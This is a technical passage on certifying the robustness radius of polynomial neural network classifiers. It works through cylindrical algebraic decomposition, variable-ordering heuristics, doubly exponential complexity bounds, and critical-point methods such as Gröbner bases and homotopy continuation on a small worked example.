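With other quantifiers, the algorithm evaluates the stacks from the top down. If the quantifier on x₂ is "for all", a cell of the line counts as true when every cell above it is true. If the quantifier is "there exists", one true cell is enough. The algorithm then applies the same rule to the cells of the line for x₁. If a variable has no quantifier, the true cells describe the values for which the formula holds. Leaving the radius unquantified would therefore give the exact range of radii on which the classifier is robust, but it would add a third variable.

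The sample points above x₁ = (−2 + √3)/5 take the most computation, because a program has to find the exact sign of B at the circle's roots there, 1 ± √(16√3 − 27)/10. It can avoid this work by keeping only the full-dimensional cells, an approach called open CAD. The example has 15 such cells, two of them in the disc, with sample points (−0.08, 1) and (0, 1). Testing these two points shows that B is not negative anywhere in the disc, but does not rule out a point where the boundary touches the disc and B is zero.

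### Radius 0.11

For a disc of radius 0.11, the discriminant of B stays the same and the roots for the circle move to ±0.11. The resultant becomes

125x₁⁴ + 160x₁³ + 57.153x₁² − 16.3872x₁ + 0.88031769,

and it now has two real roots, near 0.0869 and 0.1098. The decision boundary crosses the circle above these two values. The line has six division points instead of four, and lifting gives 77 cells.

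At the sample value x₁ = 0.1, between the two new roots, the lower arc of the circle is at x₂ ≈ 0.954 and the upper root of B is at x₂ ≈ 0.968. The cell between them is inside the disc and below the decision boundary. At its sample point (0.1, 0.96), B is −0.0272, so the classifier assigns this point to the second class. The point is 0.108 away from (0, 1), so the robustness radius lies between 0.1 and 0.108.

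### How much the projection must contain

In two variables, a discriminant that is not identically zero vanishes only at isolated values of x₁. In three variables it can vanish along a whole curve. The number of distinct roots may then change along that curve even though the discriminant stays zero (a double root may become a triple one, for example). Collins's own projection therefore includes further polynomials that determine how many roots two polynomials have in common, and these make the projection sets much larger.

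Scott McCallum showed that most of these additions are unnecessary. The discriminants, resultants and coefficients suffice if the discriminants vanish to the same order throughout each cell, a stronger condition than having a constant sign. His proof requires the polynomials to be well-oriented, meaning that none of them becomes identically zero, as a polynomial in its last variable, above a cell of positive dimension. After factoring, every set of polynomials in at most three variables is well-oriented, but a set in four or more variables may not be.

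Attention modules without the softmax give natural examples of such failures. Every term in a token's output contains an entry of that token, so when the token is zero, its output is zero whatever the other tokens are. Two tokens of dimension two give four variables. If the last variable belongs to the other token, the output vanishes identically above the line in the space of the first three variables where this token is zero. The margin polynomial of a fully connected network with generic weights avoids this problem at the first projection because its leading coefficient is a nonzero constant, but the polynomials that later projections produce may still have it.

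In 1994 Daniel Lazard proposed a projection that keeps the discriminants, the resultants, and only the leading and trailing coefficients (the trailing coefficient is the part without the last variable). If substituting a sample value a for a variable x would make a polynomial zero, his version of lifting first divides the polynomial by the highest power of x − a that divides it. His justification contained a flaw, which *On Lazard's Valuation and CAD Construction* (2015) recounts. For some years a correct proof existed only for well-oriented sets, until *Validity proof of Lazard's method for CAD construction* (2016) proved the method valid in general.

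Lazard's projection is valid more widely, but it can produce more cells. Here it includes the trailing coefficient of B, −(8x₁² + 6x₁), whose roots are −3/4 and 0. These roots become two additional division points, although nothing changes above them, and the decomposition at radius 1/10 grows from 45 cells to 73.

### The order of the variables

The hand computation put x₁ on the line and lifted in x₂. The opposite order is also allowed, because both inputs have the same quantifier, and it gives fewer cells. As a polynomial in x₁, B has the discriminant 4(25x₂² − 10x₂ + 9), which is always positive, so B contributes no division points. The resultant again has no real roots. The circle contributes the division points 0.9 and 1.1, which split the x₂ line into five cells, and lifting over these gives 33 cells instead of 45. Only five of the 33 lie in the disc. Their sample points (0, 0.9),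 (−0.1, 1), (0, 1), (0.1, 1) and (0, 1.1) are all rational, and B takes the values 0.63, 1.72, 1, 0.12 and 1.43 there. Since all five values are positive, the classifier is robust on the disc.

Published examples show larger differences. *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (Lee, del Río and Rahkooy, 2025) gives a polynomial of degree 5 in x and degree 1 in y that needs 3 cells in one order and 57 in the other. The 3-cell order lifts in y, which occurs only linearly, so there is exactly one root above every x. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) shows a pair of polynomials of degrees 4 and 2 that needs 13 cells in one order and 89 in the other. For some families of formulas, the output size is constant in one order and doubly exponential in another.

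The quantifiers restrict the choice, because the algorithm must project away the innermost quantified variables first. Within one quantifier block, any order is valid. A robustness question has a single block, so all n! orders of the n inputs are available: 6 for three inputs, 120 for five. Trying them all would usually cost more than it saves, so programs rely on rules of thumb (heuristics). del Río and England (2022), in *New heuristic to choose a cylindrical algebraic decomposition variable ordering*, describe several of them:

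- Brown's heuristic projects the variable of lowest degree first. It breaks ties by the total degree of the terms that contain the variable, and then by the number of such terms.
- The heuristic sotd computes the whole projection for every order and picks the one with the smallest sum of total degrees.
- Their own gmods projects the variable whose degrees, added up over all the polynomials, have the smallest sum.

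Brown's heuristic finds the better order for the small classifier, but only by a difference of one term. Both variables have degree 2, and they differ only in that x₁ occurs in four terms of B and C and x₂ in five. The difference comes from the circle, whose centre has x₁ = 0. The rules give little basis for choosing an order in fully connected networks, because the margin polynomial typically contains every possible monomial and so has the same degree in every input. Inputs differ more in networks with sparse weights or products of selected inputs, and the choice of order probably matters more there.

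### Three and more variables

Del Río and England compare variable orders using an upper bound on the number of cells. Let D be the sum of the degrees, in the variable being lifted, of all the polynomials at that level. These polynomials have at most D real roots above any sample point, so each cell of the level below has at most 2D + 1 cells above it. The bound is the product of the factors 2D + 1 over all levels. For the small classifier, D is 4 in x₂ and 8 in x₁, so the bound is 9 · 17 = 153, while the decomposition has 45 cells.

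Each projection removes one variable and roughly squares both the degrees and the number of polynomials. A polynomial of degree d has a discriminant of degree up to d(d − 1), and each pair of polynomials of degrees d and e has a resultant of degree up to d·e. Repeated squaring makes the bound doubly exponential in the number of variables, and the next section shows that no arrangement of cells avoids this growth in general. The following table applies the formula, using only discriminants and resultants, to a classifier with one hidden layer of squaring units and a ball around the input.

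| Inputs | Degree sums, from the last variable to the first | Upper bound on cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 8 | 153 |
| 3 | 4, 8, 36 | 11,169 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 36, 760 | 16,988,049 |
| 5 | 4, 8, 36, 760, 314,564 | about 10.7 trillion |

Actual counts are lower, because many roots are complex and many projection polynomials factor, but they still grow far too fast for CAD to be practical on an image classifier. A later section shows that quadratic margins have procedures that need much less computation than CAD.

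Depth is a milder problem. With two inputs and a margin polynomial of degree d, the discriminant of the margin has degree up to d² − d and its resultant with the circle has degree 2d. The bound on the number of cells is (2d² + 2d + 5)(2d + 5), which is 3,129 for three squaring layers. Each additional layer doubles d and multiplies the bound by about eight, so ten layers give about 4.3 billion.

The measured running times come from general collections of polynomial problems, since no comparable benchmark exists for networks. Del Río and England took the 5,942 three-variable problems in one category of SMT-LIB, a public library of test problems for SMT solvers. They ran the CAD command in Maple 2022 on each problem with all six variable orders, allowing 30 seconds per run and then 60 if no order had finished. On 343 problems, about 6%, every order timed out. Many of the remaining 5,599 were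 near copies of one another, and only 1,019 were distinct, meaning that no other problem had the same six cell counts. On these, the orders chosen by their best heuristic were on average 17% slower than the best order for each problem, compared with 25% for the best earlier heuristic.

So three variables are usually feasible, and on this collection there is little room to improve on the simple rules. The test problems are probably easier than margin polynomials of the same degree, since most come from theorem provers and similar programs and tend to be sparse.

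Results differ on random problems. In *Breaking the Data Barrier in Learning Symbolic Computation*, Jing, Zhao and Chen (2026) report that systems in a random three-variable set took an average of 6.2 seconds with the best variable order and between 33 and 52 seconds with orders chosen by four common heuristics. On a four-variable set, the averages were 0.8 seconds with the best order and about 3 seconds with the heuristics. These sets exaggerate the effect of the order because the researchers kept only problems on which the worst order takes at least twice as long as the best.

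### Choosing the order by machine learning

A poor variable order slows the computation but never makes the result wrong, so a program can safely take its order from a learned model. Shafiq and colleagues trace the idea to 2014, when researchers trained a support vector machine (a simple classifier) to choose among three heuristics for three-variable problems. Later models chose directly among the six possible orders, and several papers reported that these models beat the heuristics.

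In 2023, two groups independently found that part of this success came from a bias in the data. In the three-variable problems of SMT-LIB, one of the six variable orders is the fastest far more often than the others, and the models had learned to prefer it. Their performance dropped on a balanced test set. Renaming the variables in each problem removes the bias and produces new training examples without new timing runs, since a renamed problem has the same running times in the renamed orders. *Lessons on Datasets and Paradigms in Machine Learning for Symbolic Computation* (2024) found that balancing the data this way improved the results by 28% on average, and that enlarging the data improved them by 38%.

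Training data are scarce because every label requires running CAD in all variable orders. Jing and colleagues put the computing time at 140 CPU days for 20,000 examples. They therefore first train a Transformer on related tasks whose labels are quick to compute, such as predicting the degrees and number of terms of the projected polynomials, and then train it on the orders. The model predicted the features of the projection correctly for only about 25% of the three-variable problems, but this task was among the most useful for pretraining.

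On the random three-variable problems, the model's orders took on average 2.8 times as long as the best order, and the best heuristic's orders took 5.3 times as long. The model picked the fastest order in 62% of cases, and the best heuristic did so in 49%. On a four-variable set, where there are 24 orders, the factors were 2.5 and 3.4. Jing and colleagues also tried the models on a geometry problem with nine variables, three of them quantified. Maple 2025 did not finish within 100 seconds with any of the heuristic orders, but it took 8.8, 10.6 and 16.4 seconds with the orders from three of their models.

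This does not make nine-input networks feasible. The geometry problem has three equations of degree at most 2, with most possible terms missing, while a margin polynomial of degree 8 in nine inputs can have 24,310 terms. Better orders also gain a constant factor on average, and Jing and colleagues note that learned strategies of this kind have not yet achieved a tenfold speed-up. In the table of upper bounds, adding one input can raise the bound by a factor of a thousand or more.

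Generalisation is the other open problem. *Suggesting Variable Order for Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition via Reinforcement Learning* trains a graph neural network that handles any number of variables. It rewards orders that lead to few cells, so it needs no labelled examples. According to Shafiq and colleagues, the network clearly outperformed other methods on random polynomials like those it trained on, but its lead shrank on SMT-LIB. Simple rules may transfer better. Another group analysed which features trained models relied on and extracted a three-feature rule about as simple as Brown's. The rule matched or beat the older heuristics on the random three-variable problems of Jing and colleagues, which were not used to design it.

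### Software

QEPCAD, a program dedicated to quantifier elimination, descends directly from Collins's work. Mathematica has a built-in CAD command, and the Redlog package adds one to the computer algebra system REDUCE. Maple's RegularChains library, which del Río and England used for their timings, instead divides the complex space first and then refines the result to a division of the real space, which can avoid some unnecessary cells.

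Lee and colleagues added an open CAD with Lazard's projection to Macaulay2, a system for algebraic geometry. The package's main function takes a list of polynomials and returns a rational point where all are positive, or reports that none exists. For the small classifier, the list would be −B and −C. As a demonstration, the package solves a one-variable problem whose solutions all lie between 12/7 and √3. Testing 1,001 evenly spaced points between −50 and 50 finds none of these solutions. Macaulay2 cannot store irrational roots symbolically, so the package cannot build the lower-dimensional cells and handles only strict inequalities.

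SMT solvers such as Z3 use the same projections but build only the cells they need for one question. All of these programs are exact by design but can still contain errors. Chen and his collaborators found bugs in computer algebra systems when they ran them on their collection of 20,000 random problems.

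## Short formulas that force doubly exponential cost

The cell counts in the previous section grew doubly exponentially because each projection roughly squares the degrees. A better projection can't remove this growth for quantifier elimination in general, because some short formulas have only very long quantifier-free equivalents. *Real quantifier elimination is doubly exponential* (Heintz and Davenport, 1988) proved this with a trick that Heintz had published five years earlier. A version of the proof can be done entirely in real numbers using the Chebyshev networks from the section on one input.

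### Composing a formula with itself

Let F₀(x, y) be the formula y = 2x² − 1, which describes a single layer with input x and output y. For each n, define

Fₙ₊₁(x, y) = ∃z ∀u ∀v [ ((u = x ∧ v = z) ∨ (u = z ∧ v = y)) → Fₙ(u, v) ].

The left side of the implication is false unless the pair (u, v) is (x, z) or (z, y), so the implication holds automatically for every other pair. The formula is therefore true exactly when some z satisfies both Fₙ(x, z) and Fₙ(z, y). If Fₙ describes a network with L layers, Fₙ₊₁ describes two copies in sequence, with 2L layers. So Fₙ describes a network with 2ⁿ layers, whose output is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 2^(2ⁿ).

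Each step uses Fₙ once and adds three variables and four short equations, so the formula's length is proportional to n, ignoring the length of variable names.

| n | Variables in Fₙ | Layers | Degree of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 17 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

Setting y = 0 gives a formula Fₙ(x, 0) with one free variable, which is true exactly at the 2^(2ⁿ) roots of the Chebyshev polynomial. An equivalent formula without quantifiers can contain only polynomials in x. Suppose that none of these polynomials, except any that are zero everywhere, were zero at some root r. They would all keep their signs on a small interval around r, so the formula would be true on the whole interval instead of only at r. Every root of the Chebyshev polynomial is therefore a root of some polynomial in the formula that is not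 zero everywhere. Such a polynomial has at most as many roots as its degree, so the degrees must sum to at least 2^(2ⁿ).

A polynomial of high degree can be short, as x¹⁰⁰⁰ is. But by Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial with t terms has at most t − 1 positive roots and at most t − 1 negative ones, so the formula also needs more than 2^(2ⁿ)/2 terms if its polynomials are multiplied out. The nested form 2(2(…)² − 1)² − 1 has length proportional to 2ⁿ, which is only singly exponential.

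### Where the alternation enters

In each step, "there exists" supplies the value z that passes from the first copy of Fₙ to the second, and "for all" lets Fₙ be written once but cover both copies. Without "for all", Fₙ would have to be written twice, as Fₙ(x, z) ∧ Fₙ(z, y), and the formula would double in length at every step. The result would be the layered form of the network, with one variable per layer and only "there exists" quantifiers. For 1,024 layers, the layered form has 1,025 variables, whereas F₁₀ has 32. Moving all the quantifiers of Fₙ to the front gives the pattern ∃∀∃∀…, with 2n blocks.

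Davenport, in *Why is quantifier elimination doubly exponential?*, traces the cost to switches between "there exists" and "for all". "There exists" distributes over "or", so a program can eliminate it from each part of a long "or" separately. Virtual substitution produces these long "or" formulas and treats "for all" as "not, there exists, not". The negation turns every "or" into an "and", so the program must multiply the formula out into an "or" again before the next elimination. Multiplying out twenty two-part "or"s joined by "and" gives 1,048,576 combinations. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind avoid this step.

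Heintz and Davenport started from the equation x₁⁴ = x₂ for complex numbers, written as real equations for the real and imaginary parts. Taking powers of real numbers would not work, as a test problem for the Redlog package shows. REMIS's *The Davenport-Heintz Example* has the same shape as F₁ but uses squaring:

∃c ∀a ∀b [ ((a = d ∧ b = c) ∨ (a = c ∧ b = 1)) → a² = b ].

This is equivalent to d⁴ = 1, whose only real solutions are 1 and −1. Further steps would raise the power but not the number of real solutions. The layer 2x² − 1 avoids the problem because all the roots of a Chebyshev polynomial are real.

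In 2007 Christopher Brown and Davenport obtained the same growth from linear polynomials. They used the function that equals 2x up to x = 1/2 and 2 − 2x beyond it, which is 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2). Applying it 2ⁿ times gives a zigzag across the unit interval with 2^(2ⁿ) straight pieces, each of which takes the value 1/2 once. In *On the Brown–Davenport construction*, Davenport (2025) asks how so few equations can define so many points. For n = 5, the formula has 23 linear equations in 17 variables, one of which fixes the output at 1/2. Only 74,613 choices of these equations contain enough of them to determine a point, but the formula has 2³² solutions. If every quantifier were "there exists", each isolated solution would have to come from one of these choices. The formula also uses "for all", which lets it apply the same equation many times with different values.

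With N variables, both versions have about 2^(2^(N/3)) solutions. The complex version published in 1988 reached an inner exponent of N/5. Each step of Davenport's best variant applies the inner formula four times and uses five variables, which raises the inner exponent to 2N/5. With 17 variables, it gives 2⁶⁴ solutions instead of 2³².

### Collins's bound, and CAD without alternation

Collins proved an upper bound that is also doubly exponential. For s polynomials of degree at most d in k variables, Basu's *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* gives the running time of CAD as (sd)^(2^O(k)), where O(k) is at most a constant times k. Collins's analysis raised the degree to the power 2^(2k+8). For two variables that power is 4,096, although the decomposition for the small classifier had only 45 cells. Davenport's *Varieties of Doubly-Exponential Behaviour in Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*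 (2021) reduces the 2k in that exponent to about 1.58k for the same algorithm, partly by removing a rounding step in the proof, and McCallum's and Lazard's projections reduce it to k.

A large gap remains between k and the lower bound of 2k/5. For ten variables, ignoring constants, these exponents give 2^(2¹⁰) and 2^(2⁴) = 65,536.

Verification questions usually have a single block of quantifiers, so the argument from alternation doesn't apply to them directly. It still applies to CAD, because CAD constructs its cells from only the polynomials and the variable order, before it uses the quantifiers. For the polynomials in Fₙ(x, 0), with x first and the other variables in the order of the formula, the decomposition is fine enough to evaluate any quantifiers in this order, including the alternating ones of Fₙ. Each of the 2^(2ⁿ) solutions must therefore be a separate cell of the x line, even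 if the question has only existential quantifiers.

With a single block, a program could try another variable order, but a slightly larger set of polynomials has no good order. Up to the names of the variables, Fₙ(x, 0) contains only polynomials of the forms xᵢ − xⱼ, xᵢ and xⱼ − 2xᵢ² + 1. If we include all of these for every i and j, each order of the variables is the bad order for some copy of Fₙ. For 16 variables this gives 376 polynomials of degree at most 2, and every CAD for them has more than four billion cells. Brown and Davenport proved in their 2007 paper that such sets exist. A program that stops before completing the decomposition can sometimes avoid computing that many cells.

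### Cost by quantifier blocks

Other procedures remove a whole block of variables in one step. Heintz, Roy and Solernó (1990), in *Sur la complexité du principe de Tarski-Seidenberg*, gave one whose running time is singly exponential in the number of variables once the number of alternations is fixed. For a sentence whose blocks contain k₁, …, k_ω variables, the bound in Basu's survey is

s^((k₁+1)···(k_ω+1)) · d^(O(k₁)···O(k_ω)).

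With one block of k variables, this bound is s^(k+1) · d^(O(k)). The next section explains the critical-point method behind it. With more blocks, the exponents multiply. The ten blocks of F₅ alternate between one and two variables, so the exponent of s is (2·3)⁵ = 7,776, before a factor of 2 for the free variable. If the same 15 variables formed one block, the exponent would be 16. This upper bound is consistent with the lower bound because the number of blocks in Fₙ grows in proportion to the number of variables.

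These bounds hide large constants. In 1991, Hoon Hong estimated that for a problem with two polynomials of degree 2 in two variables, with two-bit coefficients, Collins's procedure would take less than a second, while the singly exponential algorithms of the time would take more than a million years. The robustness question for the small classifier is about the same size as Hong's problem.

### Which network questions need two blocks

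The table sorts some natural questions by their quantifiers, with the network in composed form. The last column gives the exponent of s in the bound for a network with 10 inputs and 50 weights.

| Question | Quantifiers | Exponent of s |
|---|---|---|
| Does every input in a ball get the same class? | ∀x | 11 |
| Do two networks differ by at most ε throughout a region? | ∀x | 11 |
| Do any two inputs within distance r of each other have outputs within ε? | ∀x ∀x′ | 21 |
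| Do some weights fit a finite set of training examples? | ∃w | 51 |
| Does one perturbation change the class of every input in a region? | ∃δ ∀x | 121 |
| Does a region contain the centre of a ball on which the class is constant? | ∃c ∀x | 121 |
| Do some weights make the network robust on a given ball? | ∃w ∀x | 561 |

Switching to the layered form adds variables but no blocks, because the hidden values can join the innermost block.

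The small classifier shows the difference between the two kinds of question. It assigns every input in the disc of radius 1/20 around (0, 1) to the first class. Adding (0.2, −0.1) to all these inputs moves the disc to one around (0.2, 0.9), where the margin polynomial is −1.25 at the centre and below −0.67 everywhere. This one perturbation therefore changes the class of every input in the disc. Checking it needs only "for all x", because the perturbation is known. Whether some perturbation of length at most 0.15 also works is a question with two blocks:

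∃δ ∀x [ |δ|² ≤ 0.15² ∧ (|x − (0, 1)|² ≤ 1/400 → B(x + δ) < 0) ].

Reversing the quantifiers to ∀x ∃δ gives a weaker statement, in which each input may have its own perturbation. In the original order, ∃δ ∀x, if the region is a finite list of inputs, such as a test set, the "for all" becomes a list of conditions joined by "and". The formula then has one quantifier block again, with more polynomials but only the coordinates of δ as variables.

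Both two-block questions about inputs have n variables in each block, so the exponent grows like n² instead of n. This requires far more computation, but the growth is not doubly exponential.

### When the number of inputs grows

One block is still hard if the number of inputs is unlimited. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and it is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it. Verification over a box is NP-hard even for one hidden layer of squaring units. To see why, take a graph, which is a set of points with edges between some of them, and ask whether the points can be split into two groups with at least k edges between the groups. This is a standard NP-hard problem. Give each point i an input xᵢ between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

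B = k − 1/2 − Σ (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2,

with one term in the sum for each edge. Two squaring units per edge are enough, because xᵢxⱼ = ((xᵢ + xⱼ)² − (xᵢ − xⱼ)²)/4. If every input is 1 or −1, the sum counts the edges between inputs of opposite sign. Since B is linear in each input separately, it takes its smallest value at a corner of the box. So B is zero or negative somewhere in the box exactly when the required split exists. In a triangle, for example, at most two edges can run between the groups. For k = 3 the smallest value of B is therefore 1/2, and the classifier is robust on the whole box.

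With two hidden squaring layers, the question can be harder still. Let q₁, …, qₘ be quadratic polynomials. The first hidden layer and the weights after it can compute them, the second can square them, and the output can add the squares. The margin is then zero where all the qᵢ are zero and positive everywhere else. Deciding whether a ball contains a counterexample therefore means deciding whether the equations qᵢ = 0 have a common solution in the ball. This problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, which consists of the true sentences about real numbers with a single block of "there exists" quantifiers. The corresponding complexity class, ∃ℝ, contains the problems that translate into such sentences in polynomial time. A problem is complete for the class if it is in the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time.

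Every problem in NP is in ∃ℝ, and whether the two classes are equal is open. One obstacle to proving them equal is that a solution may be too long to write down. The equations z₁ = 1/2 and zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ² force z₃₁ to be 2^(−2³⁰), which has about a billion binary digits after the point. John Canny showed in 1988 that problems in ∃ℝ can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the sentence, and therefore in at most exponential time, not doubly exponential. This limit applies to counterexample search for polynomial networks of any depth, because the search can be written in the layered form.

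Neither hardness result rules out polynomial running time for a fixed number of inputs, because the translations need more inputs as the problem grows. For example, a graph with 100 points requires a network with 100 inputs. If k is fixed, the exponent in Collins's bound (sd)^(2^O(k)) is constant, so the bound is polynomial in s and d. Arnon, Collins and McCallum, in *Cylindrical algebraic decomposition I*, credit Collins with proving such a polynomial bound on the running time of CAD. For a classifier with two inputs, the previous section's bound on the number of cells is cubic in the degree.

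Davenport's *The doubly-exponential problem in equation/inequality solving* describes the running time as "doubly exponential in n, polynomial in everything else", where n is the number of variables. It adds that n is often fixed in practice, and that running times depend very badly on the number of polynomials, their degree and the length of their coefficients. Each squaring layer doubles the degree, so a running time polynomial in the degree is still exponential in the network's depth. The layered form doesn't help, because its number of variables grows with the depth.

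## Distance to the decision boundary: critical points

The section on two inputs used a separate decomposition for each radius to show that the small classifier is robust around (0, 1) at radius 0.1 but not at radius 0.11. The critical-point method instead computes the robustness radius by finding the point on the decision boundary nearest to the input. That point satisfies a system of polynomial equations that usually has finitely many solutions. The procedures in the previous section that remove a whole block of variables in one step use the same idea.

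Suppose the boundary is smooth, meaning that the gradient of the margin polynomial B is not zero at any of its points. Each connected piece of the boundary is a closed set, so it has a point x nearest to the input u. No movement along the surface can shorten the distance from x, so the line from u to x meets the surface at a right angle. The gradient ∇B(x) is also perpendicular to the surface, and therefore

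x − u = λ∇B(x)

for some number λ, the Lagrange multiplier. A point of a surface where a chosen function, such as the distance to u, is stationary along the surface is a critical point. Every piece contains at least one critical point of the distance, so a list of all of them includes a point on every piece. If the equations have no real solution, the boundary is empty. For the margin x₁² + x₂² + 1 and the input (0, 1), for example, the only solutions are (0, i) and (0, −i), and the margin never changes sign.

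Functions other than the distance also work, and a coordinate gives simpler equations. However, as *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs* (2024) points out, a linear function may have no critical point on an unbounded piece. This happens for x₂ on the small classifier's hyperbola. For every value of x₂, B has two real roots in x₁, one on each branch, so x₂ takes every real value exactly once on each branch.

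### The critical points of the small classifier

For the input (0, 1) the equations are

x₁ = λ(−16x₁ − 2x₂ − 6),

x₂ − 1 = λ(−2x₁ + 6x₂ − 2),

−8x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂² − 6x₁ − 2x₂ = 0.

For a fixed λ, the first two are linear in x₁ and x₂. With t = 10λ, which keeps the numbers small, their solution is

x₁ = 2t(t − 2) / (5(1 + t − t²)), x₂ = (5 + 7t − t²) / (5(1 + t − t²)).

Substituting this into the third equation and clearing denominators leaves one equation in one variable:

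t⁴ − 2t³ + 3t² + 10t + 1 = 0.

The second derivative, 12t² − 12t + 6, is always positive, so the polynomial has at most two real roots. Its values at 0, −1 and −2 are 1, −3 and 25, so it has one root between −1 and 0 and another between −2 and −1. The other two roots are complex.

| t | x₁ | x₂ | Distance to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1034 | 0.0982 | 0.9630 | 0.1050 |
| −1.2804 | −0.8751 | 0.5836 | 0.9691 |
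| 1.692 ± 2.165i | −0.332 ∓ 0.114i | 0.187 ± 0.560i | not real |

The two real critical points lie on different branches of the hyperbola. The nearer one is (0.09825, 0.96295), and its distance from the input, about 0.105, is the robustness radius. We can check this by hand. B is about −0.00003 at that point, and the displacement from the input, (0.09825, −0.03705), is −0.01034 times the gradient (−9.498, 3.581). The radius is also less than 0.108, the distance to the misclassified point found earlier.

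The classifier is robust on the disc of radius exactly 0.105. The squared distance of a critical point simplifies to 4t²(1 + t²) / (5(1 + t − t²)²), and the root t lies between −0.103443 and −0.1034425 because the polynomial is negative at the first number and positive at the second. Every t in this interval gives a distance above 0.105. The robustness radius is 0.1050011, so a calculation rounded to four digits could not have decided the question.

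With more than two classes, a point where the predicted class ties with a rival is on the decision boundary only if no third class has a higher score there. Including these conditions for k classes gives a system with n + k − 1 unknowns. Alexandr and colleagues proved that one can drop the conditions, solve a system with n + 1 unknowns for each rival, and take the smallest distance. This works because no rival overtakes the predicted class on the line from the input to the nearest tie with any rival, so no third class has a higher score at that point.

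The number of real critical points depends on the input. For this classifier, Alexandr and colleagues found two at the input (0, 0) and four at (10, 0). A curve of degree 6, the Euclidean distance discriminant, separates inputs with two real critical points from inputs with four. At the input (−2, 0), which lies on the curve, two critical points merge at (−4/5, 2/5). Inputs near the curve are harder for numerical solvers because two solutions almost coincide.

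### Counting the solutions

The number of complex critical points is the same for all inputs outside a thin exceptional set, and is called the Euclidean distance degree (ED degree) of the boundary. The hyperbola has ED degree 4. A short calculation gives the ED degree for a generic margin polynomial of degree D in n inputs.

Leave out the equation B = 0 at first. The remaining n equations in n + 1 unknowns describe a curve. For the small classifier, eliminating λ gives the curve x₁² − 11x₁x₂ − x₂² + 9x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 = 0. Let eₙ be the degree of the curve, which is the number of complex points it shares with a hyperplane. On the hyperplane xₙ = uₙ, the last equation becomes 0 = λ·∂B/∂xₙ. If λ = 0, then x = u, which is one point. Otherwise ∂B/∂xₙ = 0, and the other equations describe the same kind of curve with one input fewer. By Bézout's theorem, which says that generic intersections have as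 many complex points as the product of the degrees, this case contributes (D − 1)eₙ₋₁ points. Therefore

eₙ = 1 + (D − 1)eₙ₋₁, with e₁ = 1.

For the small classifier, the line x₂ = 1 meets the curve at the input (0, 1) and at (2, 1), where ∂B/∂x₂ is zero. Finally, B = 0 has degree D and meets the curve in D·eₙ points, so the generic count is

D(1 + (D − 1) + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹).

| Degree D | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
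|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 9 | 93 | 3,069 | 3,145,725 |
| 4 | 16 | 484 | 118,096 | 6,973,568,800 |

For D = 2 the count is 2n. For larger D each additional input multiplies it by about D − 1. A ten-input network with three squaring layers, whose margin has degree 8, therefore has about 377 million critical points. Alexandr and colleagues proved that networks with generic weights reach the generic count if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Narrower layers can lower the count, as the next section describes.

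Most of these solutions are not real. For random networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, the same paper bounds the expected number of real critical points by a constant times D^(n/2), compared with about Dⁿ complex ones. With one input and D = 8, the expected number is 8/√15, or about 2.1. The solvers described below cannot exploit this, because they find the complex solutions first and then select the real ones.

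### Exact solution with Gröbner bases

The hand calculation worked because the gradient of a quadratic polynomial is linear. For higher degrees, computer algebra systems use Gröbner bases. The method first fixes an order on the monomials, so that every polynomial has a leading term. A Gröbner basis of a system is an equivalent set of polynomials whose leading terms divide the leading term of every polynomial that follows from the system (by adding multiples of its members). In a lexicographic order, where any monomial containing x₁ outranks all monomials without it, the basis typically has a triangular form. For the small classifier it is

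t⁴ − 2t³ + 3t² + 10t + 1,

50x₂ − (3t³ − 2t² + 8t + 49),

50x₁ − (4t³ − 11t² + 19t + 7).

The first polynomial determines t, and the other two give x₂ and x₁ for each root. This form requires that different solutions have different values of t. If two solutions share a value, a random linear combination of the variables can replace t.

A rational univariate representation expresses the coordinates as fractions of polynomials in t, like the formulas for x₁ and x₂ in the hand calculation. The standard version uses the derivative of the first polynomial as the common denominator, because the numerators then tend to have much shorter coefficients. Either form reduces the problem with n inputs to a problem with one. A program isolates the real roots of the first polynomial, as in the section on one input, and computes the coordinates from them to any precision.

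*msolve* (Berthomieu, Eder and Safey El Din, 2021) describes an open-source library that carries out these steps. The library first computes a Gröbner basis in an order that ranks monomials by total degree, because computing a lexicographic basis directly usually takes far longer. Each step combines many polynomial divisions into one Gaussian elimination on a large matrix. The library then converts the result to the lexicographic order using a square matrix with one row per solution, counted with multiplicity. If the system comes from a distance problem, the size of this matrix is the ED degree. Finally, the library isolates the real roots with a method based on Descartes' rule of signs.

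Rational coefficients can become very large during such a computation. msolve therefore repeats the algebra modulo many primes, where every coefficient fits in a machine word, and reconstructs the rational coefficients from the remainders. On Katsura-14, a standard test system with 8,192 complex solutions, msolve took 15 days on one processor core, and neither Maple nor Magma finished within six months. Its representation of the solutions occupies about 5.6 billion bits, or 700 megabytes.

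### Numerical solution by following paths

Homotopy continuation avoids long coefficients by working with floating-point numbers. It starts from a system G with known solutions and deforms it gradually into the target system F:

H(z, s) = γ(1 − s)G(z) + sF(z), with s running from 0 to 1.

Each solution of G traces a path as s increases. The program takes a small step along the path's tangent, corrects the result with a few iterations of Newton's method, and repeats until s = 1.

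The random complex number γ keeps the paths apart. Without γ, a program going from z² − 1 to z² + 1 would follow the roots of z² − 1 + 2s as s goes from 0 to 1, and these roots collide at 0 when s = 1/2. With γ = i, the equation becomes z² = (i(1 − s) − s) / (i(1 − s) + s). The right side is never zero or infinite on this interval, so the two paths stay separate and end at i and −i.

The start system must have at least as many solutions as the target. A simple choice is a system whose number of solutions is the product of the degrees of the target's equations, which is 2³ = 8 for the small classifier. Four of the eight paths lead to critical points and the other four go off to infinity. For a generic margin of degree 4 in eight inputs, this choice would require following 262,144 paths to find 13,120 critical points, so where possible, programs use start systems with a number of solutions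 closer to the number of critical points.

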